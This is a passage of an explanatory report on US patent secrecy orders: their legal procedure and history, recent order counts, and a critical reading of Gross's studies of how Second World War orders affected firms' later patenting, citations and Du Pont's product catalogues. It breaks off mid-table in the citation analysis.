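# How compulsory secrecy orders on inventions affect later research

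## What a secrecy order does and how its effects can be measured

A secrecy order from the US patent office halts a patent application and forbids disclosure of the invention. The office issues one when a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. Several thousand orders are in force at any time. Most cover work that the government paid for or took part in, but some cover the work of private inventors who never had a government contract.

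Secrecy orders are meant to keep foreign rivals from copying American inventions. They may also harm the inventor and everyone who would have built on the invention had they known of it. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, looked for this harm in some 11,200 orders from the Second World War. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues did the same in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), with orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. The two studies are probably the most direct evidence available on the harm secrecy would do in a newer field, for instance if the government classified AI safety techniques (methods for making an AI system behave as intended, or for checking whether it does).

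### From filing to release

In July 2007 Budimir Damnjanovic applied for a patent on a method of spraying fluid to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. *Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026) gives a chronology of what happened next. The book is self-published and hostile to the secrecy programme, so its dates may be unreliable, but they fit the statutory procedure well enough to serve as an example.

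The patent office first screens applications for sensitive matter. About 25 of its nearly 9,000 examiners do this as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each application, according to a court motion by the examiners' union summarised in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The union had an incentive to give low figures, because it wanted to show that national security is a minor part of its members' work. The screeners use a list of sensitive technologies, and the current list is not public. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Still Going Strong* (2010) reported that the government had refused to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Federation of American Scientists' document collection, *Invention Secrecy*, includes a 1971 edition of the list and a redacted 2009 edition.

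The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the head of the interested agency can notify the Commissioner of Patents that publication *might* harm national security. If it doesn't, the Commissioner lets the Department of Defense and the other designated defence agencies inspect the application, and every official who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement. One of those agencies must then conclude that publication *would* harm national security, so the statute gives private inventors slightly more protection. In both cases, the Commissioner must issue the order if the agency requests it. Damnjanovic received his order on 22 January 2009, some eighteen months after filing, about when the patent office would ordinarily have published the application.

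According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), examination normally continues under a secrecy order until the application is ready for allowance. The office then holds the application and does not grant the patent or publish anything while the order lasts. If the examiner issues a final rejection, the applicant must appeal to keep the application alive, but the office will not normally hear the appeal until the order ends. If the agency shows that examination would be a risk, the Commissioner seals the file. Damnjanovic's application reached the point of allowance in November 2011 and stayed there for more than three years.

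While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor may not disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad without permission. Anyone who knowingly violates these restrictions risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the applicant forfeits all claims against the government based on it, including claims for compensation.

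Compensation is the inventor's main remedy. The applicant can claim it once the office gives notice that, apart from the order, the application is ready for allowance. It covers the damage from secrecy and any government use of the invention. The applicant first asks the agency that wanted the order. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. Damage is hard to prove because an inventor who could not show the device to customers has no sales, offers or licensees to point to. In *Constant v. United States*, as described by Sierra IP Law, the court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because the evidence of damage was speculative.

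Damnjanovic did a little better. The Air Force turned down his claim in 2012, he and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014, and they settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the settlement that FAS lists. (Rehan has a confidential settlement in 2017 instead. The court document is the better evidence.)

An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it for a further year any number of times if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, an order runs until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. An applicant can petition for release, but the USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency for decision. The applicant can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) writes in *Your patent sucks* that the inventor cannot ask a court to lift the order.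 Few people petition or appeal. The USPTO expects five petitions a year to rescind an order and twenty to disclose or modify, while more than 6,000 orders are in force.

Once the agency no longer objects, the Commissioner can rescind the order and the application can become a patent, as Damnjanovic's did on 6 January 2015. Often, though, no patent seems to follow. Agencies released 77 inventions in fiscal 2018, and when FAS asked what had become of them, the patent office had no record of a patent on any of them.

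### The law from 1917 to the Invention Secrecy Act

Congress first gave the patent office the power to issue secrecy orders in 1917, for the First World War. It revived the programme on 1 July 1940, shortly after the fall of France and well before the United States entered the Second World War. Under the 1940 secrecy law (Public Law 700), the office could keep an invention secret for as long as needed if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, the only penalty for an inventor who disclosed the invention was losing the patent rights.

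Congress then tightened the law twice, as Gross recounts. In 1941 it added the fine and prison term that still apply. It also banned people from filing any US invention abroad without permission, even if no order covered it. Inventors who filed abroad first had avoided the original law because their inventions were already disclosed. In 1942 Congress extended the law for as long as the country was at war.

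Wartime review favoured secrecy. An examiner who thought an application touched on national defence sent it to a special division of the patent office, where technical staff from four agencies read it. One recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. Gross quotes a contemporary who wrote in 1945 of a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave the order in place. The inventor could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and claim payment for its use if a patent was eventually granted.

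The General Rescinding Order lifted nearly all wartime orders on 30 November 1945. The wartime power to issue them remained in force until 1952, when the emergency formally ended and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 took over. The new law kept the same prohibitions and penalties, but it limited each order to one year, subject to renewal, and gave the applicant a right of appeal. It also offered compensation for damage caused by secrecy, whereas the 1940 law had offered payment only for government use. The yearly review may not restrain agencies much, since they renew most orders year after year, as FAS reported of the 2017 figures.

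At a meeting in August 1945, before a peacetime system existed, representatives of several agencies worried that it would slow technological progress and lead inventors to hide their work. Firms and lobbying groups raised similar concerns in 2012, when the patent office asked for comments on whether it should also suppress inventions for the sake of *economic* security. They said that inventors would lose technical information and that companies would do less research or keep it out of the patent system. A decade later, Gross wrote that little was known about the effects.

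### How many orders are in force

The patent office counts its orders by fiscal year, ending on 30 September, and FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the counts:

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New, Type 1 | New, Type 2 | New, Type 3 | New, outside the Department of Defense | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 34 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 21 |
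| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 56 | 0 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 84 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 145 | 103 | 102 | 6 | 0 |

The types differ considerably in severity. A Type 1 order controls exports. The inventor can still share the technical data for legitimate business purposes and file for patents in certain countries, but must prevent any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. Under a Type 2 order, the applicant must handle the application like any other classified material, with secure storage. Type 3, the general order, is for cases that fit neither description. Agencies outside the Department of Defense also use it.

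New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy (from 55 to 168), the Air Force (43 to 113) and the Defense Technology Security Administration (2 to 46), a Pentagon office that deals with export controls, account for almost all of the increase. Type 2 orders grew fastest. Neither FAS, alongside the figures, nor USPTO, in its 2025 notice on the programme, gives a reason for the increase. The figures would look the same whether the agencies had changed policy or cleared a backlog in a single year.

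The available figures for fiscal 2025 fit a one-off somewhat better. Hansen and Rehan both put the total at 6,543, and Rehan got the figure from the federation. A web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its stated date, reports 102 new orders and 30 removals. These numbers match the total exactly (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543), so new orders seem to have dropped back below their 2023 level. However, none of these sources is an official publication, and figures for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, do not seem to be out yet.

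"John Doe" secrecy orders apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. FAS calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance, a problem cryptographers faced in the 1970s. John Doe orders accounted for 43 of the 85 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2018 and none in 2024, and Hansen reports 18 for 2025. Swings this large may partly reflect how officials record the orders. These figures do not support Sierra IP Law's claim that secrecy orders have increasingly affected private technologies.

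Secrecy orders are still rare. The union's motion cited about 50 a year among 600,000 applications, which was roughly right for 2020 but far too low for 2024. Even the 356 orders in 2024 amounted to about one for every 1,700 applications, compared with about one in 25 during the Second World War.

### Four restrictions in one order

A secrecy order withholds the patent and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention, selling or licensing it, or filing for a patent abroad. Each of these restrictions could affect later research differently.

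Without a patent, the inventor cannot stop imitators or collect royalties, so the research earns less and the firm may invest in another field instead. But other people are also free to use the same idea if they come up with it themselves.

When a secrecy order keeps an invention from other inventors, they have to discover it themselves. How much inventors ordinarily learn from patents is disputed. Gross cites legal scholars who point out that patent attorneys have reason to disclose as little as possible and that inventors have reason not to read earlier patents at all. But a secrecy order also prevents inventors from sharing the invention in journal articles, conference talks and conversations with colleagues at other firms.

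The ban on sale follows from the ban on disclosure, since it is hard to sell or license an invention without describing it. The firm can still use the invention in-house and offer it to the government, and a Type 1 order allows more than that. Patents are national, so an inventor who is barred from filing abroad can lose foreign rights, and lifting the order later does not restore them. During the war, National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade. Other firms feared that foreign competitors would reach the world market first.

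Because all four restrictions usually begin and end on the same day, the total effect alone cannot show why fewer inventions follow. Other people may not have known of the first invention, or its owner may have lost money and given up. The restrictions may even have opposite effects. If patents tend to discourage others from related work, then withholding a patent encourages later work while silence suppresses it, and the total effect of the order is smaller than the effect of silence alone. This difference matters for fields where people seldom rely on patents, because only the effect of silence carries over to them.

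### Counting the inventions that follow

Both studies measure later invention largely by forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. Suppose an antenna patent of 1950 that was once secret has three forward citations, from patents on an improved antenna in 1953, a radar set in 1957 and a television receiver in 1961. If comparable antenna patents of 1950 that were never secret average five, the shortfall is two citations, or 40 per cent. Economists match the affected patent to these comparable ones, called control patents, on field, year and similar traits to estimate what would have happened without secrecy.

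The measure misses improvements that firms keep as trade secrets and those that scientists publish without patenting. It also counts a trivial variation as much as a breakthrough. A citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned from the cited document, because patent examiners add references that the inventor may never have seen. Inventors also use ideas without citing their source.

Later inventors cannot see a secret patent to cite it, so citation counts can miss follow-on inventions. If a second engineer reinvents a secret antenna a year later, improves it and patents the improvement, the new patent will not cite the original. A researcher who finds a shortfall in citations therefore still has to show that fewer follow-on inventions were made.

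### Hidden inventions and chosen inventions

Researchers cannot see an invention while it is under a secrecy order. Outsiders do not know what the 6,471 applications under order at the end of fiscal 2024 describe, or how many of the inventions someone else has since made independently. A study can cover only inventions that the agencies have released and that the owners still thought worth patenting. FAS lists six patents from formerly secret applications for fiscal 2014 and three for 2015, and those nine may well be unusual. An invention that an agency still keeps secret after thirty years is missing from the data, and it could be the one whose secrecy did the most harm. A mass release like that of 1945 avoids much of this problem, because nearly everything came out together.

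The other problem is that agencies choose inventions for secrecy because they are important. Secret patents would therefore differ from ordinary ones even if secrecy had no effect, so comparing the two can understate or overstate its effect. Suppose the average patent in a field receives five citations, and a sensitive invention in that field would have received eight if it had been public. If secrecy cuts that to five, a comparison with the average shows no effect, even though secrecy removed three citations. But a device for steering torpedoes might have received only two citations in peacetime whatever the patent office did, since few civilians want one. The same comparison would then wrongly suggest that secrecy removed three.

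Control patents reduce the error but do not remove it. A researcher can match patents on class, filing year and owner, but the reviewers acted on what they read in the application, and two patents in the same class and year may have looked very different to them. When one decision ends nearly all orders on the same date, researchers can use the length of an order as a part of the secrecy that the reviewers, at least roughly, did not choose. An application made secret in early 1942 stayed secret for well over three years, while a similar one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for about six months. The two still differ in age, and possibly in how urgent the reviewers thought they were, so the comparison also needs ordinary patents from both years.

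## The firms that received secrecy orders in the Second World War

In a 2023 study in *Management Science*, Gross bases his total for the wartime orders on Army legal records, which list 11,182 up to 14 June 1945. Few followed because the programme was winding down. Orders peaked in 1943 and 1944, when inventors were filing the fewest patent applications. By 1943 applications had fallen by nearly half as firms moved people and materials into war production.

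The share of applications made secret, one in 25 overall, varied enormously by field. These are the ten patent classes with the highest shares:

| Patent class | Share made secret, 1939–1945 | Highest share in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Cryptography | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| Radar | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| Acoustic wave systems | 29.6% | 55.9% |
| Synthetic resins and rubbers | 28.6% | 62.4% |
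| Wave transmission lines and networks | 28.1% | 51.8% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry | 25.9% | 51.9% |
| Electric lamps and discharge devices | 25.6% | 42.4% |
| Electrical circuits and systems | 22.0% | 52.0% |
| Radio antennas | 21.1% | 56.0% |

The table covers only applications that later became patents, including those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Most of the fields in the table had civilian customers as well as military ones. Synthetic rubber goes into car tyres, and the hydrocarbon class includes catalytic cracking, a way of refining fuel. The owner of a secret patent in these fields could therefore lose civilian business.

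### How the reviewers decided and how the programme ended

The reviewers had no written standard. One of them, at the War Production Board, said in 1945 that his two criteria were whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. Neither criterion covers what the owner or other inventors would lose. Gross found no sign in the agencies' memoranda that the standard changed during the war, although the share of reviewed applications made secret rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945.

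The patent office warned recipients in its standard letter that an order did not indicate the invention's value or mean that the government planned to use it. It advised them to offer the invention promptly to the War or Navy Department, which offered little hope to a firm with no military customer. Firms and universities with wartime research contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were better placed, because the government was already paying for much of their research and they could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers.

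Only 306 of the nearly 135,000 patent owners in the 1940s had research contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), but they included Bell Labs, General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont. These contractors filed about 19 per cent of patents, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the secret ones during the war. The remaining secret patents belonged to owners without OSRD contracts.

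The programme ended quickly. On 30 August 1945 the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, met the agencies to discuss how to lift the orders faster. The War Department wanted to keep some inventions secret, so the participants agreed to give agencies 90 days to list exceptions. Ooms issued the General Rescinding Order the same day, to take effect on 30 November. OSRD made sure the atomic patents stayed sealed, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

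Eighteen per cent of the secret patents that Gross could trace were already public by 30 November, though the agencies seem to have released most of those in 1945 as well.

### Finding the secret applications

Gross found the orders in the archives of three agencies that had advised the patent office or received inventions from their owners. OSRD's files identify 4,837 secret applications, those of the Office of Production Research and Development 2,047, and those of the Army's Judge Advocate General 5,976. Many applications appear in more than one archive, so together the files identify 8,475, about three quarters of all secret applications.

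OSRD's files also contain some 24,000 of the forms on which reviewers recorded their recommendations. Gross had two contractors transcribe them independently and settled the differences himself. Together with the production office's index cards, the forms identify about 19,000 applications that reviewers considered but left public, of which 13,131 became patents. These are a useful comparison group because an examiner had thought each one sensitive enough to send for review.

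Of the 8,475 secret applications, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The rest were either abandoned or still secret. Two applications on cryptography became patents only in 2000. Gross left the Manhattan Project patents out of his analysis because the General Rescinding Order did not apply to them. Those patents typically took ten to twelve years to be granted.

The gaps in the data probably make the measured effects too small. If an order is missing from the archives, the firm that received it looks less affected than it was, which blurs the difference between more and less affected firms. Abandoned applications leave another gap, because Gross took owners' names from granted patents. A firm that received an order, dropped the application and gave up on the field may look barely affected or not appear in the data at all.

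### Measuring a firm's exposure

Comparing a firm's patenting before and after its first secrecy order can give a misleading picture of how the firm reacted. A firm can receive an order only when it has just filed an application, and firms tend to file in bursts. Suppose a radio maker runs one large project from 1941 to 1943, files eight applications and receives its first order in 1942. Because of the project, its filings rise before the order and stay high for a year afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would make the later filings look like a result of the order, even if the order had no effect or did some harm.

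Gross therefore left the war years out of the outcome and used them only to measure exposure. He calculated each owner's secrecy rate, the share of its applications from 1940 to 1945 that the office made secret, and related it to the change in the owner's patenting between the 1930s and the years after the war. His equation is:

Yᵢₜ = Σₜ βₜ · SecrecyRateᵢ · Periodₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

In the main version, *i* is one owner in one broad technology field, such as a chemical firm in a branch of chemistry, and *t* is a five-year period. Y is 1 if the owner filed at least one patent in the field during that period and 0 otherwise. SecrecyRate ranges from 0 to 1, and Period indicates the observation's five-year period. The term α accounts for anything constant about an owner in a field, such as its size, and δ accounts for changes that affected all owners alike, such as the end of the Depression. The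 term ε is the variation left unexplained.

The coefficient β measures the difference in the likelihood of patenting in the field between owners with a secrecy rate of 1 and owners with a rate near 0, relative to the same difference in 1930–34. A negative β after the war means that owners with high secrecy rates stopped patenting in the field more often.

Every owner in the main sample had at least one patent from before 1940 and at least one secrecy order in the field. Requiring a secrecy order excludes owners whose work was unrelated to military subjects, who might have differed in many other ways. The comparison is therefore between owners with many orders and owners with few.

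### Patenting again in an affected field

The main sample has 727 owner-field pairs. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Small owners are those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940.

| | Pairs | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 727 | 0.173 | −0.270* | −0.304* | −0.245* |
| Non-contractors | 392 | 0.086 | −0.396* | −0.382* | −0.255* |
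| Contractors | 335 | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.026 |
| Small owners | 181 | −0.269 | −0.670* | −0.646* | −0.401* |
| Large owners | 546 | 0.134 | −0.217 | −0.181 | −0.179 |

Suppose a firm filed ten radio applications during the war and the office made five of them secret. Its secrecy rate is 0.5, and half of −0.270 is −0.135, so in 1946–50 the firm was 13.5 percentage points less likely to file any radio patent than a similar firm with a rate near zero. If the second firm had a 70 per cent chance of patenting in radio again, the first had a 56.5 per cent chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is wide, running from about 5 to 22 points.

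This calculation assumes that each additional order does the same harm, which seems wrong. When Gross grouped the pairs by secrecy rate, those with rates between 25 and 75 per cent were only 8.8 points less likely to patent in 1946–50 than those with lower rates, a difference that could be chance. For pairs with rates above 75 per cent, the drop was 27.1 points. So 13.5 points is probably too high for the typical firm with half its filings secret, though small owners in the middle group had a statistically significant drop of 33 points.

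The orders ended in 1945, but their effect was still present in 1956–60. Gross suggests that it lasted because changing the direction of research is expensive. For example, a firm that had moved its engineers from radar to household radios would have had to rebuild a team and its know-how to go back. The prospect of peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act may also have kept firms away from the affected fields.

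Contractors show no such drop. In 1946–50 their estimate differs from that of non-contractors by 0.515, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By 1956–60 the gap is small enough that it could be. Gross attributes the difference to contractors having the government as a customer. But contractors were also much larger than other firms on average, and large owners, with and without contracts taken together, show a smaller and statistically uncertain drop. Gross did not split the sample by both contract and size, so his results cannot separate the two explanations.

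The measure also favours large owners, because Y records only whether an owner filed at least one patent in five years. A company with a big laboratory would probably do that even if it cut its research in the field by half. The estimates for contractors and large owners therefore show that few of them left a field, but they could have scaled back considerably without affecting the result.

The opposite error is likely for small owners. An inventor who filed one application during the war and had it made secret has a secrecy rate of 100 per cent, whereas General Electric would reach that rate only if all its applications were made secret. Many of the owners with high rates are therefore people who seldom patented. The sample was chosen so that all of them had a patent before 1940, but they may not have had one afterwards. Some would have stopped patenting after the war even without a secrecy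 order, and the equation's estimate of the effect of secrecy would wrongly include this.

Gross's estimates do not control for the number of wartime filings. Nor did he repeat the exercise with the share of an owner's applications that reviewers examined and left public, which would have been a good test. The estimate for small owners is already −0.269 in 1935–39, before any orders existed. It is too imprecise to prove an earlier decline, but measured from the late 1930s the drop in 1946–50 would be about 40 points, well short of 67. The sign of the effect is plausible. Its size for small owners is probably exaggerated. (His results on citations compare patents with each other, so they do not have this weakness.)

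He also looked at owners who were new to a field during the war. The estimates for them are large, −0.601 in 1946–50 and −0.459 in 1956–60, but they add little because these owners had no earlier patents in the field to compare with, and the problem of the one-time inventor is most severe for this group.

### Patenting in any field

An owner who stops patenting in radar may move into television or stop patenting entirely. To see how many stopped entirely, Gross ran the same equation with one observation per owner and period. Y is now 1 if the owner filed a patent in any field, and the secrecy rate covers all the owner's wartime filings.

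| | Owners | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 476 | 0.118 | −0.272* | −0.358* | −0.211 |
| Non-contractors | 377 | 0.059 | −0.294* | −0.353* | −0.186 |
| Contractors | 99 | 0.101 | −0.043 | −0.185 | 0.085 |
| Small owners | 258 | −0.226 | −0.470* | −0.509* | −0.319* |
| Large owners | 218 | 0.157 | −0.311 | −0.451 | −0.200 |
| One field before 1940 | 87 | −0.519 | −0.614* | −0.850* | −0.672* |
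| Several fields before 1940 | 389 | 0.137 | −0.324* | −0.367* | −0.217 |

Some heavily affected owners stopped patenting, at least for a while. Gross reports this in his summary of the work, where he also writes that firms shifted their patenting away from affected fields. The evidence for a shift is weaker. The results show owners leaving affected fields, but none of the estimates measures whether the same owners filed more patents elsewhere.

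The estimates here do not clearly support Gross's description of large owners as less affected. The estimate for large owners in 1951–55 is −0.451, close to that for small owners, but it is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect or a very large one. Few large owners had most of their patents made secret, so the data contain little information about how secrecy on that scale affects large owners.

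The largest estimates are for owners whose earlier patents were all in one field. This fits the idea that firms with no other field to move into gave up, but these owners' patenting was already declining before the war. Gross sorted owners into groups by secrecy rate. Among one-field owners, those with rates above 25 per cent were 62 percentage points less likely to patent in 1935–39 than those with the lowest rates, again compared with 1930–34, a statistically significant difference. The gap grew to 79 points in 1946–50, so at most a small part of it could be due to the war.

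### Less invention or fewer patents

A firm that stopped patenting may have stopped inventing, or it may have continued and kept its results as trade secrets to avoid a secrecy order, which the patent office could issue only on an application it received. If the firm stopped inventing, the country lost inventions, but if it kept them secret, the country lost only their publication, which left other inventors with less to build on.

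Gross leans towards the view that firms cut back on research, because small firms reacted most. He argues that large firms should have reacted most if firms had mainly switched to trade secrets.

The premise comes from *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017), a study of American states that strengthened their trade-secret law from 1981 onwards. In Png's model, a product combines several technologies. For each one, the firm weighs the cost of patenting and the risk that a competitor will invent around the patent against the risk that a competitor will reverse-engineer a secret. Stronger legal protection for secrets leads firms to keep some technologies secret instead of patenting them, but it also makes more products worth selling, which leads to some new patents. Png found that manufacturers filed 38.6 per cent fewer patents a year after the change, and that the effect later shrank. Companies with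 higher profit margins and more research spending reacted most strongly.

This supports Gross's argument only indirectly. Firms that spend heavily on research are often large, but a small laboratory can spend heavily for its size and a large manufacturer can spend little. The legal change was also different, because the states made secrecy more attractive, whereas wartime orders made patents less attractive. A small firm that had been forced to go without a patent for three years might well have decided never to file again.

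Firm size may not distinguish the two reactions in any case. In a companion study in *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) found that the same state laws were associated with more research at larger companies and in high-technology industries, including 3.2 per cent more for the average pharmaceutical company. Larger companies apparently adjusted both their research and their patenting. If so, a weak reaction among large firms in the 1940s is puzzling under either interpretation, unless the measure failed to detect a stronger one. That could easily have happened, because a large firm that moved half its inventions into trade secrecy would still have filed at least one patent in five years.

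It also matters whether an invention is a process or a product. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger trade-secret protection disproportionately reduced patents on processes. A competitor can take apart a radio, but it cannot easily see how a refinery makes its fuel. Some of the wartime fields, such as catalytic cracking, consisted largely of processes that even a small firm could have kept secret. Gross did not separate processes from products, which would have been a more direct test than firm size.

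The end of the war may also have caused the decline. Owners with high secrecy rates tended to work on the most military kinds of invention, and demand for those collapsed in 1945. The equation does not remove this effect, because it removes only changes that affected all owners equally. However, contractors did much military work and show no drop, and the most heavily affected fields did not shrink. Patent classes in the top quarter for secrecy grew faster than classes with no orders before, during and after the war, apart from a dip in 1946–48. So the fields as a whole may have lost little even if some firms left them. Gross draws no firm conclusion about the overall effect on these fields, because they were already growing faster before the war and he had no clean comparison group.

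Secrecy orders probably drove some small firms without contracts out of their fields. How much research the country lost as a result is unknown. Research budgets or laboratory staff lists could settle the question better than patents can, but the study includes neither.

### Du Pont's catalogues

A firm may leave a field because it can't sell what it invents there. Even at the time, it was unclear how far a secrecy order prevented sales. An invention's owner could perhaps sell a machine with a secret part deep inside it without disclosing anything, but a new chemical is harder to sell without telling customers what it is.

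Gross therefore turned to the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer of the time and the one with the most secrecy orders. He collected words that first appeared in the title of a chemical patent filed between 1940 and 1945 and reduced them to their stems, so that "antibiotic" and "antibiotics" count once. After removing words unrelated to chemistry he had 572 stems, 45 of them from secret patents. He then searched for them in five editions of the catalogue:

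| Edition | Stems from public patents (of 527) | Stems from secret patents (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 40 (7.6%) | 2 (4.4%) |
| 1944 | 50 (9.5%) | 0 |
| 1946 | 59 (11.2%) | 1 (2.2%) |
| 1949 | 61 (11.6%) | 3 (6.7%) |
| 1955–56 | 81 (15.4%) | 6 (13.3%) |

In the 1944 and 1946 editions, stems from secret patents are almost absent, and the difference from stems from public patents is statistically significant. The difference is no longer significant by 1949 and has nearly disappeared by 1955–56. Stems from patents that reviewers examined but left public appear about as often as those from other public patents in every edition, which makes it less likely that military subject matter alone kept the stems from secret patents out. Nearly all orders had ended by 1946, but the gap in that year is unsurprising if companies need time to bring a chemical to market.

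The gap amounts to only four missing words in each of two consecutive editions, though. If secret stems had appeared as often as public ones, the 1944 catalogue would have contained about four. The chance of finding none would then be around 1 per cent if the words are independent, so the gap is probably real. Gross also repeated the search allowing for one wrong character, in case the scanning software had misread the old print. The result held for whole words but weakened for stems.

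A word is also an imperfect stand-in for a product. The 1938 catalogue, which predates all of the patents, contained 42 of the stems, so some of the words must have referred to familiar substances. A chemical that Du Pont made only for the Army might be missing from a commercial catalogue whether or not it was under a secrecy order.

Most of the result comes from words in other companies' patents. Du Pont's own patents supplied only 74 stems, 13 of them secret, too few to analyse separately. The secrecy orders may therefore have done more to stop Du Pont from licensing or reselling outside inventions than to keep its own products off the market. Gross looked for catalogues from Dow Chemical and American Cyanamid to widen the test but found none.

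Chemical terms from secret patents were missing from one leading manufacturer's catalogues during the war and appeared there later. The catalogues contain no sales figures, so they cannot show how much money the inventions' owners lost. Customers may have lost less than the owners did, because another company could have sold them a different chemical for the same purpose. The catalogue result applies best to goods whose sale reveals the invention. The owner of a radar component or a refining process may have been better able to earn money from it while the order lasted.

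## Inventions that built on the secret patents of the war

Secrecy orders may also have prevented other people from making inventions that built on the secret ones. Gross found that later patents cited the secret patents of 1939 to 1945 more often than others of the same class and filing year. This comparison cannot reveal the loss, because the agencies chose the more important inventions for secrecy.

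The average patent in his data has 4.6 forward citations. Patents that reviewers examined and left public have 0.9 more than patents that never went to review, and secret patents have another 1.6 on top of that. The extra citations come from more owners and patent classes, not from a few companies citing the same patent repeatedly.

### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Gross got around this selection with the General Rescinding Order, which meant that inventions filed early in the war were usually secret for longer than those filed late. This is visible in how long the patent office took to grant the patents (an asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, here and below):

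| Filing year | Average years to grant, all patents | Extra years for secret patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.3 | 2.5* |
| 1941 | 2.4 | 2.3* |
| 1942 | 2.7 | 1.3* |
| 1943 | 3.0 | 0.8* |
| 1944 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1945 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

The extra delay differs from the length of the order. An application from 1942 would have spent almost three years in examination anyway, so part of its time under secrecy added no delay. Orders on the earliest applications also started late. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), the first draft of the study, reports that only 918 of the 11,182 orders were issued by the end of 1941. On average, the secret applications from 1940 had waited more than two years for review, while those from 1945 had waited about two months.

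If every order began at review and ended on 30 November 1945, these waiting times imply that the typical order lasted roughly three years for applications filed in 1940, 1941 or 1942, two years for 1943, a little over one year for 1944 and half a year for 1945. Filing year is therefore a crude measure of how long an invention was kept secret, and it barely separates applications from the first three years.

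Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose 80 per cent of the secret antenna patents filed in 1940 have at least one forward citation, against 85 per cent of similar public ones, and the figures for 1945 are 92 and 87 per cent. The secret patents go from five points behind to five points ahead, a change of ten points. If the reviewers picked equally important inventions in both years, importance raises the secret patents' figure by the same amount each time and cancels out. The ten-point difference would then be the effect of longer secrecy.

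Gross estimated this change with the following equation:

Yᵢ = Σₜ β₁ₜ · Secretᵢ · Yearₜ + Σₜ β₂ₜ · Reviewedᵢ · Yearₜ + γ₁ · Secretᵢ + γ₂ · Reviewedᵢ + α(class and filing year) + λ(grant year) + εᵢ

Y is 1 if any later patent cited patent *i* by 1979 and 0 otherwise. Secret is 1 for patents that had a secrecy order, and Reviewed is 1 for every patent that reviewers examined, whatever they decided. The coefficient γ₁ is the gap in Y in 1940 between secret patents and patents that reviewers examined but left public, and β₁ₜ is the change in that gap between 1940 and year *t*. α removes differences between classes and filing years. λ is included because nobody can cite a patent before the office grants it. The sample runs from July 1940, when the 1940 secrecy law took effect, to June 1945.

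This equation cannot measure the effect of secrecy compared with openness. If even six months of secrecy did harm, that harm also affected the patents of 1945, so the estimate leaves it out. (The later study, of patents filed between 1982 and 2000, does compare secrecy with openness.) Adjusting for grant year may also remove some of the harm from the estimate, because secrecy orders themselves delayed grants. The adjustment compares secret patents with ordinary ones that were granted late for some other reason.

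### Which patents lost citations

The estimates below are in percentage points. The first three columns of estimates give the change since 1940 in the gap between secret patents and reviewed patents that stayed public. The last column gives the change in the gap between reviewed patents that stayed public and unreviewed patents.

| Filing year | Secret, all owners | Secret, non-contractors | Secret, contractors | Reviewed but public, non-contractors |
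|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | −2.4 | 2.6 | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| 1942 | 1.1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| 1943 | 1.8 | 8.6* | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| 1944 | 2.0 | 6.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| 1945 | 3.0 | 12.9* | −1.6 | −1.0 |

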